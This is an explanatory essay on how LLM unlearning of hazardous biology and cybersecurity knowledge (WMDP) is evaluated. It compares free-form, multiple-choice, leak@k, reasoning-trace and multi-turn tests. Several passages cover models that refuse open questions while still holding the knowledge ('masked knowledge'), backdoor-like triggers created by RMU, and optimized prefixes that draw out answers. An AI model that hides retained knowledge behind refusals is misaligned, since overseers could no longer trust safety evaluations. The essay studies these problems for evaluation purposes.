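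The simplest way to turn a multiple-choice question into a free-form one is to delete the options. "Which planet in the Solar System is the largest?" still makes sense without them, and the correct option, Jupiter, becomes the reference answer. The task gets harder because the model has to produce the name instead of ranking it above Mars, Venus and Mercury. Someone who knows only that the largest planet is a gas giant would pick Jupiter from that list, but might write "Saturn" without it.

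Other questions don't work without their options. "Which of the following is a moon of Jupiter?", with the options Titan, Europa, Triton and Phobos, has dozens of right answers once the options are removed, and a judge who compares "Ganymede" with the reference answer, Europa, may mark it wrong. "Which of the following statements about Jupiter is false?" can't be answered without the statements. Questions that ask for the best or most likely choice are also hard to convert, because the answer depends on the alternatives.

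Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, removed the options from 70 randomly chosen WMDP questions, 30 on cybersecurity and 40 on biology. Five questions on their published list still contain "which of the following", and several more ask for the most or least likely choice. Without the options, even a model that knew the subject perfectly could miss the intended answer to these questions.

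One remedy is to rewrite each question so that it stands alone, and to drop any that can't be rewritten this way. The remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full set, so a fair comparison also needs the multiple-choice score on the same subset.

### How judges mark written answers

Written answers need a judge because a program can't grade them by checking a letter, as it can with multiple choice. Counting the words an answer shares with the correct one works badly. In an example from *Leak@k*, the correct answer is that an invented author "predominantly writes in Historical Fiction". A model's reply that the author predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy gets the genre wrong, but it still scores 0.8 out of 1 for word overlap and 0.83 for similarity of meaning, as measured by a standard text-comparison model.

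The *entailment score* avoids this. A small classifier, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, labels the model's answer as implying the correct answer, contradicting it, or doing neither. The score is the share of answers labeled as implying the correct one. If the correct answer is that Jupiter is the largest planet, "Jupiter, by a wide margin" counts as correct. "Jupiter or Saturn" does not, although it shows some knowledge. "The fifth planet from the Sun" is right, but the classifier would need some knowledge of astronomy to label it correctly.

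A large language model can grade answers like that last one on a scale, but the grades need careful interpretation because an answer can often get credit without being correct. In *Leak@k*, OpenAI's o3-mini is given the question, the correct answer and the response. It scores the response 3 if it explicitly supports the correct answer, 2 if it shows relevant knowledge that doesn't directly support it, and 1 if it is uninformative. On the planet question, a remark that large planets consist mostly of hydrogen and helium could earn a 2. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme, with four grades, for the reasoning a model writes before its final answer.

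Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 10 for how well it answers the question, which is closer to grading helpfulness than to checking facts. In one case, the base model declined the request but offered general information about the subject, and GPT-4 gave it an 8.

| Experiment | Options in the model's prompt | Judge | Scale | Mark for gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | Entailment classifier | Right or wrong | Wrong |
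| Hu and colleagues | No | GPT-4 | 1 to 10 | 1 |
| *Leak@k* | No | o3-mini | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | o3-mini | 1 to 4 | 1 |

Free-form scores have no fixed chance level, because nobody can calculate how a model with ordinary biology knowledge but no hazardous knowledge would score on open WMDP questions under a lenient judge. Finding out requires testing a model that was never trained on the hazardous material, and none of these four experiments did that for WMDP. A lower free-form score after unlearning therefore shows that something changed, but not how far the model is from real ignorance.

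### Written answers with the options still in view

Fan and colleagues made the widest comparison of written answers, applying twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The base model had an entailment score of 70 percent on the biology questions. The score was 38 percent after ELM, 24 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO), 16 percent after RMU and 2 percent after NPO. DPO here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

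Fan and colleagues call this open question answering, but the setup they describe includes the four options in the prompt. They also put two worked examples before each question, with answers in the form "C. tiger", to keep the model's output within the options. The classifier checks whether the option the model wrote matches the correct one.

This makes the entailment score much like the output score, and the results support that similarity. Doshi and Stickland's output scores were 71 percent for the same base model and 11 percent for their own RMU version of it. The RMU result therefore mostly confirms, with a different scoring tool, that RMU models often fail to write a usable choice, and is not independent evidence about free-form answers.

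ELM scored 38 percent without any Hindi filler, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 1,273 questions, random error is under three points either way, so the model must have retained some of the relevant knowledge or been able to work out some answers from the options.

DPO's 24 percent and RMU's 16 percent are hard to interpret without the answered share.

The updated version of the paper uses three judges to score the answers, which helps guard against any one judge's quirks. But the model was still shown the same input, so all three judges are scoring answers to a multiple-choice question.

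Fan and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where RMU and NPO came out closer together, at 34 and 28 percent.

### Near-zero scores from gibberish

NPO's free-form score of 2 percent on Llama looks like the best result. Its multiple-choice score was about the same as RMU's, so the free-form answers seem to show much deeper forgetting.

The NPO model has stopped writing sentences. In the sample that Fan and colleagues print, it keeps repeating a fragment that resembles a username. The token scores show why. NPO lowered the scores of all four answer letters, and it also made the model, in effect, very confident in meaningless tokens. The model's four top tokens were all meaningless, yet they scored much higher than the base model's top choices.

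A model that writes gibberish scores zero whatever it knows, but tests on unrelated subjects can show whether it has a general problem with writing or has forgotten only selected material. Fan and colleagues used two tests that require the model to write, GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and IFEval (which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer). NPO did much worse than RMU on them, although the two methods had similar average scores on three multiple-choice tests of general ability. On one of those three, MMLU, NPO still scored lower, with 46 percent to RMU's 60 percent.

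Math problems don't resemble the biology forget set, so this loss means that NPO damaged the model's writing in general. Some of its low score on WMDP must come from that damage, but the score alone doesn't show how much. DPO kept nearly all of the base model's performance on GSM8K and IFEval, so its score of 24 percent is probably more specific to biology, though the model may have learned to refuse questions it could still answer.

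TAR, a variant of RMU designed to withstand later tampering, also did much worse than plain RMU on the two writing tests. Ranking these methods by how little the unlearned models write about biology would favor the methods that most damage the models' other abilities.

Fan and colleagues warn that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning. But their results for models unlearned with RMU and NPO don't show hidden knowledge emerging in free-form answers, since both models did worse when writing an answer than when choosing a letter. Multiple choice instead overstated how much of the original model remained usable.

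### Right letters without right sentences

Hu and colleagues ran an early test with no answer options at all, giving the 70 open questions described above to the older Zephyr-7B. The base model averaged 5.92 out of 10. After RMU, it averaged 1.89, barely above the minimum of 1. RMU therefore suppressed free-form answers about as thoroughly as letter choices, although its training included no questions in either format.

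The team then trained the unlearned model further on general background material, to test whether harmless text on related subjects would restore the knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. They had GPT write paragraphs, based on public articles, about the terms that appeared in 15 of the questions, and they filtered out anything that answered a test question.

| Zephyr-7B | Letter score (percent) | Free-form mark (1 to 10) |
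|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.8 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9 | 1.89 |
| After RMU and further training | 48.1 | 2.24 |
| After RMU, a layer reset and further training | 40.3 | 4.84 |

Further training recovered 83 percent of the loss in the letter score but only 9 percent of the loss in the free-form score. Most of the model's written answers were still a single token repeated. The free-form test alone would have made this unlearning look robust, even though the model could again distinguish right options from wrong ones nearly as well as before unlearning.

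Hu and colleagues do not establish why the two measures gave different results. A plausible reason is that choosing a letter takes one prediction, while writing an answer takes dozens, and each new token becomes part of the next input. As the model adds technical terms to its answer, the input becomes more similar to the forget set. Scrambling that is too weak to change the choice of a letter might therefore still disrupt a sentence after a few words.

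The last row of the table supports the idea that damaged weights were keeping the model from writing answers. Before the further training, the team zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted. The free-form mark rose to 4.84, recovering 73 percent of its loss, while the letter score recovered less than half of its own. Zeroing the layer evidently removed something the model needed for choosing options, but allowed it to write again.

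Some of that 4.84 may not reflect recovered knowledge. The judge gives higher scores to relevant, informative text, and the model had just been trained on such text. In another of the team's experiments, a retrained model answered a question about smart-home security with a general essay on smart homes and received a 6. A judge given the correct answer might have been stricter.

The same experiments show that the lowest possible mark proves little about whether a model has lost the knowledge. One version of Zephyr-7B, unlearned with NPO by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, averaged exactly 1 on the open questions, which means that every answer was worthless. After further training on the background material, it averaged 5.08. For gradient ascent, a simpler method that just raises the loss on the forget texts, the average rose from 1.67 to 5.2.

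Averages can also hide individual failures. On one of the 70 questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent wrote a detailed answer that scored 8, the same as the base model's. A developer worried about misuse may care more about one good answer to a dangerous question than about the average score on the other 69.

### Asking the same question many times

All the scores so far come from one answer per question. But users can ask a chat model the same question again and get different answers, because most services pick each token partly at random. A fact that is missing from the most likely answer may appear if the question is asked fifty times.

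*Leak@k* measures this risk. Each answer receives a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the correct answer it contains, and the metric is the expected score of the best of k answers:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ)

If answers are simply right or wrong, this is the chance that at least one of k is right.

To estimate it, one could draw k answers and keep the best score, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The *Leak@k* team instead draws a larger number n, which was 200 in their experiments, and averages the best score over every possible group of k answers. For right-or-wrong scores with c correct answers among the n, the average has a simple form:

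estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model answers the planet question four times. It writes "Saturn", a string of symbols, "one of the gas giants" and "Jupiter", and a judge scores these 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Leak@1 is the average score, 0.375. Leak@2 is the average of the best score in each of the six possible pairs. That best score is 0 in one pair, 0.5 in two and 1 in three, so leak@2 is 4/6, or about 0.67. Leak@4 is the best of all four scores, which is 1.

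When k is large, leak@k can be high even if correct answers are rare. Two correct answers among 200 give a leak@1 of 1 percent and a leak@128 of 87 percent.

The results also depend on two settings that control how random the answers are. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the candidate tokens. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. With top-p at 0.2, that set is often a single token, so 128 answers may be nearly identical. With both settings at 1, the model samples from all tokens at their original probabilities.

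For the free-form WMDP test, the team removed the answer options and had o3-mini grade the responses of unlearned Zephyr-7B models. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, the RMU model leaked almost nothing, however many responses the team sampled. With both at 1, leakage rose clearly as the number of samples grew. The NPO model produced gibberish and scored zero under both settings. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding on Llama that the NPO model gave meaningless tokens such high scores that random sampling would seldom pick anything else.

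The RMU result is the best evidence that an unlearned model sometimes answers in free form what it gets wrong as multiple choice. In one printed example, the model chose a wrong option, but its explanation named part of the correct one.

The team describes how such an answer can emerge. If the first token of a forgotten fact comes up by chance, the rest often follows easily. In their example, a model had unlearned news articles, one of which gave the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland as £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18, and always taking the most likely token would never have produced it. Once the 4 was in place, the later digits the team lists had probabilities from 0.64 to 0.86.

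### How much of the rise is guessing?

Repeated sampling also raises the score of a model that knows nothing. If it picks one of four letters at random, the chance of at least one correct pick is 25 percent after one try, 90 percent after eight and 99 percent after sixteen. *Leak@k* also applies its metric to the multiple-choice version of WMDP, where the RMU model's score climbs with k and the NPO model's stays flat at 26 percent. Random guessing would produce a steep climb and always answering B would produce the same flat score, so neither result is much evidence of what the models know about biology.

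Guessing the correct answer is harder without options, but still possible. One of the news questions is about a Polish bus route, numbered 666, that was due to be renumbered. The correct answer is 669. A model trained without the articles got it right in at least one of 64 attempts, presumably because a number close to the old one is a natural guess.

TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, lets the team measure this properly because they can train a model on everything except the facts to be forgotten. They tested a small Llama model on 400 questions about 20 authors, with both randomness settings at 1. The figures are entailment scores, in percent, for the best of k answers.

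| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Taught, then unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| Taught, then unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Never taught the facts | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |

The model that never saw the facts reached 62 percent with 128 tries. Some of the questions are about things like an author's genre, which have few possible answers, so repeated guesses can succeed. The classifier may also accept a few answers that it shouldn't.

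NPO's 74.5 percent is about 12 points above what ignorance alone would produce, compared with 26 points for the model that still had the facts. NPO did not remove all of the knowledge, but most of the rise with k would have happened even if it had.

BLUR-NPO, a variant that treats forgetting and retention as two linked problems, scored below the never-taught model at every k in the table. This also doesn't look like ignorance, because a model that avoids the right answer more often than chance would predict may still retain some information about it.

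No such baseline exists for the free-form WMDP result, so the share of RMU's leakage that comes from guessing is unknown. It could be large, because general biology knowledge would help a model guess and the judge gives partial credit for relevant knowledge. A stricter test would check whether the model gives the correct answer more often than equally plausible wrong ones. This would also better reflect what an attacker needs, because someone with 128 conflicting answers and no answer key must still work out which is correct.

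### Answers that show up in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before giving a final answer, so their output contains free-form text even when the question is multiple choice. A test that scores only the final letter leaves nearly all of that text unchecked.

Wang and colleagues applied RMU to two early reasoning models, versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-14B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They had o3-mini grade each piece of the models' reasoning on the WMDP biology questions from 1 to 4. Grade 1 is irrelevant or uninformative text, grade 2 adds relevant knowledge, grade 3 correctly rules out a wrong option, and grade 4 points to or supports the correct answer. They counted everything above grade 1 as a leak.

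| Model | Final answers correct (percent) | Reasoning that leaks (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, before unlearning | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama-8B, after RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-14B, before unlearning | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-14B, after RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 |

RMU brought both models to nearly the same final accuracy, but the larger one leaked on almost a third of the questions. In one printed example, the model writes in its reasoning that option C is correct and explains why, then gives A as its final answer. This is the clearest case of a model writing down knowledge it appears to lack when judged by its multiple-choice score.

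It is hard to tell how common such cases are. A model with no knowledge that picked an option at random and argued for it would support the correct answer on a quarter of the questions and get a grade of 4 on those. Llama's leak rate is below 25%, and Qwen's is only six points above it. A model that knows ordinary biology would also get some grades of 2 and 3 without any hazardous knowledge.

It would be more useful to know how often a model reaches the right option in its reasoning but gives a different final answer. If this happened much more often than the reverse, where the model reasons toward a wrong option but answers correctly, the unlearning would be acting mainly on the last step. The overall leak rate doesn't separate these cases from lucky guesses.

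Wang and colleagues tried to stop the models from reasoning by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would normally go, but the models often reasoned in the answer instead. The leak rate fell by only about one point for Llama and four for Qwen. Penalizing words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to mark a change of direction in the reasoning, had a similarly small effect.

Including the model's reasoning in the forget set did work. Wang and colleagues split the biology texts into segments, had the model reason about each one, and applied RMU's forget loss to that reasoning too. They also added a retain loss on worked solutions to math problems. Without it, the Llama model's score on three reasoning tests fell to zero. With both additions, final accuracy stayed at about 31 percent, and the leak rate dropped to 1 percent for Llama and 0 percent for Qwen.

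A rate of zero is suspiciously low for a model that still scores 68 percent on MMLU. Someone who had studied biology but never read a paper on pathogens could still say something relevant about many of these questions, or sometimes rule out an absurd option. The new method seems to stop the model from discussing the subject at all, much as the original RMU removed ordinary virology along with the dangerous part.

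## Does the verdict depend on how the question is built and the answer read?

An unlearned model can look ignorant or knowledgeable depending on how testers read its answer, even when the question stays the same. The gap between readings is widest for NPO and gradient ascent. Some of these models had letter scores of 25 percent, yet got most of their missed questions right once the testers ruled out their first choice. RMU's letter score is more trustworthy in this respect, but a single term from the forget topic can make an RMU model fail harmless questions it would otherwise answer.

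### Letters and option texts

Feng, Xu and colleagues compare two rules for reading a multiple-choice answer from a model's probabilities in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). The first rule gives the letter score:

chosen letter = the ℓ among A, B, C and D with the highest Pr(ℓ | p)

Here p is the full prompt, with the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer". The second rule gives the text score:

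chosen option = the a among a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ with the highest (1/|a|) × log Pr(a | q)

Here q is the question without its options, and |a| is the number of tokens in option a. Pr(a | q) is the probability that the model writes the option's exact words after the question, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the option's tokens. This product tends to be smaller for longer options, so dividing by the length keeps them from scoring lower just because they are long.

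The two rules can disagree about a model that has lost nothing. Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, and a model gives these probabilities:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of each token in the text | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.20 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| B. Nitrogen | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| C. Carbon dioxide | 0.15 | 0.02, 0.90 | −2.01 |
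| D. Argon | 0.05 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The letter rule picks nitrogen, which is correct. The text rule picks carbon dioxide, although the model is more than five times as likely to write "nitrogen" (0.10 against 0.018). "Dioxide" is almost certain after "carbon", which raises that answer's average per token.

Other versions of the text rule would give other results. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) lists three: using the log probability as it stands, dividing it by the number of characters, and subtracting the log probability the option would have without the question. The first would pick nitrogen here. Two phrasings of the same answer can also get different scores, because the calculation uses the exact tokens (*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, 2026).

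The letter rule requires a model to process all four options and connect its choice to a label, so a model can retain the fact that the answer is nitrogen and still fail to output B. Unlearning could damage either ability without removing the fact.

Whether an unlearned model seems to regain knowledge can depend on the scoring rule. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models further, the letter score on the WMDP biology questions tended to return to the base model's level, but the text score did not, particularly after NPO. This resembles the RMU model that regained its letter score but still could not write an answer. In another of their experiments, an optimized prefix raised the letter score to 53.9 percent, but only 26.3 percent of generated answers were correct. Elsewhere they seem to describe the lower figure as a text score, which would change its meaning because guessing gives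 25 percent under text scoring and far less when a model has to write the answer unaided.

At least some of the effect of unlearning also seems to depend on the format of the training text, and not only on its subject. The team took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions, using NPO, and another that had unlearned it from research papers, using RMU, then retrained each on material in both formats. Accuracy generally came back after fewer examples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format.

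### The same questions under three tests

Feng and colleagues also tested three models on three versions of the first 100 questions from each WMDP subject. The models were Zephyr-7B, a version of it unlearned with RMU on biology and cybersecurity, and a version unlearned with NPO on biology.

In the first version, the correct letter only has to be more probable than the other three. In the second, it has to be more probable than every other token in the model's vocabulary, so the model fails if a stray symbol is more probable. In the third, the model generates its most probable response, which has to match the text of the correct option. These were the results on the biology questions:

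| What counts as success | RMU, compared with the base model | NPO, compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter beats the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| Correct letter beats every other token | Much lower | Much lower, though less so than RMU |
| Model writes the correct option's text | Lower | Higher |

A developer who ran only the first version would conclude that neither RMU nor NPO had done much. The second version alone would suggest that both had worked. The third alone would suggest that RMU had worked but that NPO had made the model more willing to give hazardous answers.

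These success rates, however, count the questions for which the team found a short string of tokens that drew out the correct answer when added after the question. The string had to be shorter than a set limit to count as a success. The search could use up to 5 tokens for each of the two letter tests and up to 20 for the text test.

The method comes from research on memorization, which uses a measure called the adversarial compression ratio:

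compression ratio = tokens in the answer ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 4-token prompt makes a model write a 12-token line of a poem, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 3. A high ratio suggests that the model has stored the line, because the prompt is too short to have supplied it.

That reasoning is much weaker for a single letter. Feng and colleagues estimate that each token in an optimized string can carry about 15 bits of information, so five tokens can carry about 75, while specifying one of four letters takes only two. The search also starts from the correct answer, so the string could steer a model to the right letter even if the model knew no biology, an objection the team itself raises against other tests. This may be why the first version barely separates the three models. A useful control would be to search for strings that draw out the wrong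 options. If those were just as easy to find, finding a string that produces the right letter would be little evidence that the model knows the answer.

The text test is less exposed to this problem because the model has to produce whole phrases, but its results for NPO are mixed. On the biology questions, the median compression ratio was 2.50 for the base model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By that measure, NPO made the answers harder to draw out, even though it raised the success rate. These results can both be true if the NPO model needed longer strings on a typical question but stayed within the limit more often.

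The ratios are also hard to compare across subjects. The RMU model had a median of 1.83 on cybersecurity, which it was supposed to have unlearned, while the base model, which had unlearned nothing, had a median of only 1.67 on chemistry. Longer answers raise the ratio for a string of the same length, so the difference may come from answer length rather than from what the models know.

NPO's rise on generated text is also surprising because the NPO models in other studies mostly wrote gibberish. The training data may explain this. If this is the same NPO model that unlearned from multiple-choice questions, it may have learned to avoid answer letters while keeping most of its ability to write about biology. The comparison with RMU would then reflect the format of the training data as well as the unlearning method.

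The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ranking of unlearning methods depends on the test, but weaker evidence that an NPO model would give more correct answers to someone who simply asked it a question.

### What a fifth option reveals

The usual test makes a model choose one of four options, with no way to choose none. *Leak@k* adds an apology as a fifth option, and the NPO model chose it 94.2 percent of the time.

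The model chose one of the four real options only about 6 percent of the time. On the ordinary test, its accuracy was 26 percent, which could come from considering the options and guessing. But a model that avoids all four options would still have to pick one, and might pick whichever it avoids slightly less. A forced choice can't distinguish these two cases.

*Leak@k* treats NPO's result as a sign of excessive forgetting, which fits the gibberish the model writes, so the apology may not be an honest admission of ignorance. A test in *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also supports this doubt. The test added an "I don't know" option to the WMDP questions, then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. A model that chooses the option for its meaning should stop choosing it after the swap.

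They also shuffled the position of the "I don't know" option among the five places. When it was always in the same place, models unlearned with methods from the gradient-ascent family, which includes NPO, had chosen it far more often than other models. With shuffling, their rates dropped toward the 20 percent expected by chance, which shows that they had mostly been choosing a position. These models had also lost much of their general knowledge, so it would have been surprising if they had become better at judging the limits of what they know.

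This doesn't fully explain the *Leak@k* result. *Leak@k* ranked the options by the probability of their text, so a preference for the letter E should matter less. But an apology is a stock phrase, in which each word makes the next one easy to predict. If the scoring averages over length, the apology gets the same advantage as "carbon dioxide" in the earlier example. Replacing the apology with an equally common but irrelevant sentence would show how much of the 94.2 percent depends on its meaning.

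Gu and colleagues also describe a case where the two formats lead to opposite verdicts. A model trained to refuse forget-set questions often refused open questions about the hazardous material but kept a high accuracy on the multiple-choice version. Someone who tested only written answers would think the unlearning had succeeded. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge, and here the multiple-choice score is more informative.

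### A second try in the same conversation

Chat models usually answer questions within a conversation, but the standard test asks each question on its own. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) measured the difference this makes for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, using letter scores throughout.

In one condition, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another, they told the model when it was wrong and also removed its first choice from the letters they compared. The table gives results for the biology questions in percent. The last column covers only the questions that a model missed the first time. Guessing among the three remaining letters would score 33% on these.

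| Model | First answer | After reconsidering | Missed questions, first choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67 | 66 | 49 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25 | 41 | 68 |
| Llama, NPO | 25 | 48 | 60 |
| Llama, RMU | 27 | 27 | 37 |
| Zephyr, base | 63 | 55 | 51 |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent | 25 | 29 | 62 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25 | 25 | 59 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32 | 29 | 35 |

After gradient ascent, Llama missed three quarters of the questions, then got 68 percent of those right once it could no longer repeat its first choice (last column). The base model's figure is lower only because it missed fewer questions, and those were the ones it found hard.

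A likely explanation is that many of these models gave the same letter almost every time. A model that always answers D scores about 25 percent whatever it knows, and removing option D reveals how it ranks the other three. Pan and Wang don't report how often each model chose each letter, but their scores support this explanation. On the cybersecurity questions, for example, three versions of Zephyr unlearned with different methods all scored exactly 26.57 percent, which would be very unlikely unless they gave nearly identical answers.

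The fault also affected non-hazardous subjects. Llama's MMLU score fell from 57 percent to 25 percent with gradient ascent and 28 percent with NPO. These methods seem to have broken the model's ability to choose answer letters in general, so its near-chance scores on WMDP were little evidence of forgetting, even though an ideal unlearned model might have scored the same.

The request to reconsider is a stricter test of what the models know, because it contains no information about the answer. The largest recovery came from a Llama model trained with NPO and an added loss on ordinary text. Its accuracy rose from 25 to 53 percent, which restored about two thirds of what unlearning had removed. Pan and Wang suggest that such a request may trigger additional reasoning, but the testers read off a letter immediately, so the models could not write any reasoning. A simpler explanation seems to be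 that the longer input disrupted the habit of giving one letter.

RMU held up much better. With the first choice removed, Zephyr's accuracy on missed questions was within the margin of error of guessing, and Llama's was only three or four points above guessing. Pan and Wang see RMU's stability as a sign of rigid behavior rather than deeper erasure, partly because the RMU models often repeated an answer after being told it was wrong. That may describe how the models respond to feedback, but it doesn't explain the last column, where they couldn't repeat an answer and their choices among the remaining letters still showed very little knowledge.

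Feedback can also create the appearance of recovery. When Pan and Wang told the RMU version of Zephyr which of its answers were wrong but left all four letters available, its accuracy rose from 32 to 40 percent. With the same feedback, a model that guesses at random would rise from 25 to 50 percent if it always replaced a wrong answer with a random different letter. Zephyr changed about a third of its wrong answers, and about 34 percent of the changed answers were right, almost exactly the one in three that guessing would produce.

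In a separate experiment, Pan and Wang placed a conversation of five other questions, with feedback, before the question they scored. This raised the biology accuracy of some gradient-ascent and NPO models, but by at most about ten points. Llama's scores rose even when the earlier questions were about sociology, so part of the gain probably came from practice at answering. The RMU models' scores changed little after a conversation about sociology and fell to about 25 percent after one about hazardous biology.

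### When an unlearned model fails harmless questions

The biology conversation also sharply lowered the RMU models' scores on ordinary questions. On MMLU, the RMU version of Llama fell from 55 to 23 percent, and the RMU version of Zephyr fell from 54 to 25. After a conversation about sociology, they scored 61 and 55 percent. The base models showed no such drop, so the unlearning must have caused it.

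A much smaller change can have a similar effect. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) took harmless MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a term that appears often in the biology forget set. In a question about the largest planet, the options might become Jupiter, Venus, Mercury and the virus, which is obviously wrong. They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the virus could have been a correct choice.

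The base Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, as expected when a wrong option becomes easier to rule out. The RMU version lost about 28 points across MMLU and nearly 30 in college biology, which left it close to chance. A version that combined RMU with latent adversarial training, meant to make the forgetting harder to undo, did worse than chance in every category tested.

This experiment shows directly that a model can score low on multiple-choice questions and still have the knowledge they test. The RMU model could answer many of these questions in their original form. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, and its score fell because of a term in an incorrect option.

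*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares this behavior to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU's training can unintentionally create such a trigger by teaching the model to scramble its activations in response to particular terms, which then have the same effect in a harmless question.

More recent measurements suggest that the damage depends heavily on what text is added and where. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested MMLU questions first with content related to the forget set inserted, then with a whole WMDP question placed in front. The figures are percent accuracy on the harmless MMLU questions.

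| Unlearning method | Plain question | Forget-topic content inserted | WMDP question placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 |

Inserting content lowered the RMU model's score by only about five points here, far less than in Thaker and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments altered the questions differently, and a striking term among the answer options may lower the score more than a related phrase elsewhere in the question.

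Written answers fail in the same way. Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly named chlorophyll. When they added a preface mentioning biosecurity to the same question, the model wrote a few words followed by repeated letters.

The paper's own method, RA², is meant to fix this. It moves activations on hazardous text towards nearby activations that the model produces on ordinary text, whereas RMU uses an arbitrary target. With RA², the later layers still receive input they can process. The method kept more of the accuracy on harmless questions in both altered versions, though it still lost almost 14 points when a WMDP question came first.

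The same weakness affects how WMDP scores should be interpreted. The altered MMLU questions contained one term from the forget topic, whereas WMDP biology items often have such terms in the question and in several options. This supports the earlier suspicion that the options alone can make an RMU model fail a reworded question, whether or not it knows the answer. A better test would reword both the question and the options in everyday language, or leave out the options and compare the text scores of the unlearned and base models.

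## How much of the remaining score reflects hazardous knowledge?

Possibly none of the biology score that remains after RMU reflects hazardous knowledge. Zephyr-7B after RMU still picks the right letter on about 31 percent of the biology questions, six points above guessing. But models of similar size that were not trained on the hazardous papers score around 40 percent on the same test, because some questions reveal their answers and others need only ordinary biology. Some of the cybersecurity questions are harmless, and the forget set may not cover most of what the cybersecurity questions test.

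A score near 25 percent doesn't conclusively show that a model has lost the hazardous knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues measured biology accuracies of 25.0 percent after RMU and 26.1 percent after SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The scores were nearly the same, but RMU held up much better under attack.

### Right answers without the question

The clearest case of a high score without knowledge comes from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, answered more than 60 percent of TOFU's multiple-choice questions correctly without having been trained on those authors. In one example, the question mentions an author's Chilean background, and only one of the six options describes Chilean themes. The other options contain words such as "mistakenly"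 and "incorrect".

WMDP has subtler clues to the correct answer. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the biology questions, and options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 46 percent from always picking the longest option. The two teams may have measured length or settled ties differently. By either figure, picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores more than ten points higher than Zephyr does after RMU.

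Shuffling the options does not remove these clues. The sparse autoencoder paper found 172 questions that a small model, gemma-2b-it, answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of them, it chose the correct option in every order even without seeing the question. Some of the 39 may be luck, since a model that ignores the question and picks the same option in every order will be right about a quarter of the time.

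*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) studied why models do well on this kind of options-only test. A model may have learned that certain options, such as those containing "not", tend to be right or wrong whatever the question. It may also compare the options with each other or infer the question from them. If three options are odd numbers and one is even, the even one is a reasonable guess.

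O'Brien and colleagues used the options-only test to sort the WMDP biology questions. Three much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, scored 55, 51 and 50 percent from the options alone. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.81 percent) correctly. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. Memorized test answers are unlikely to explain this, because the training data of Llama 3.3, the highest scorer, reportedly ends before WMDP came out.

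O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 shortcut questions and treat the other 868 as a harder, more reliable test. The harder set still contains some clues. The published accuracies imply that the three models averaged about 30 percent on it, again without seeing the questions.

"Shortcut" is also a slightly misleading name, because answering from the options alone can take real knowledge. If the options are "Jupiter is the largest planet", "Venus is the largest planet" and so on, anyone who knows which planet is largest can answer without seeing the question. Several of the shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues print are like this, with one true statement about biology and three false ones.

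### Models that never read the material

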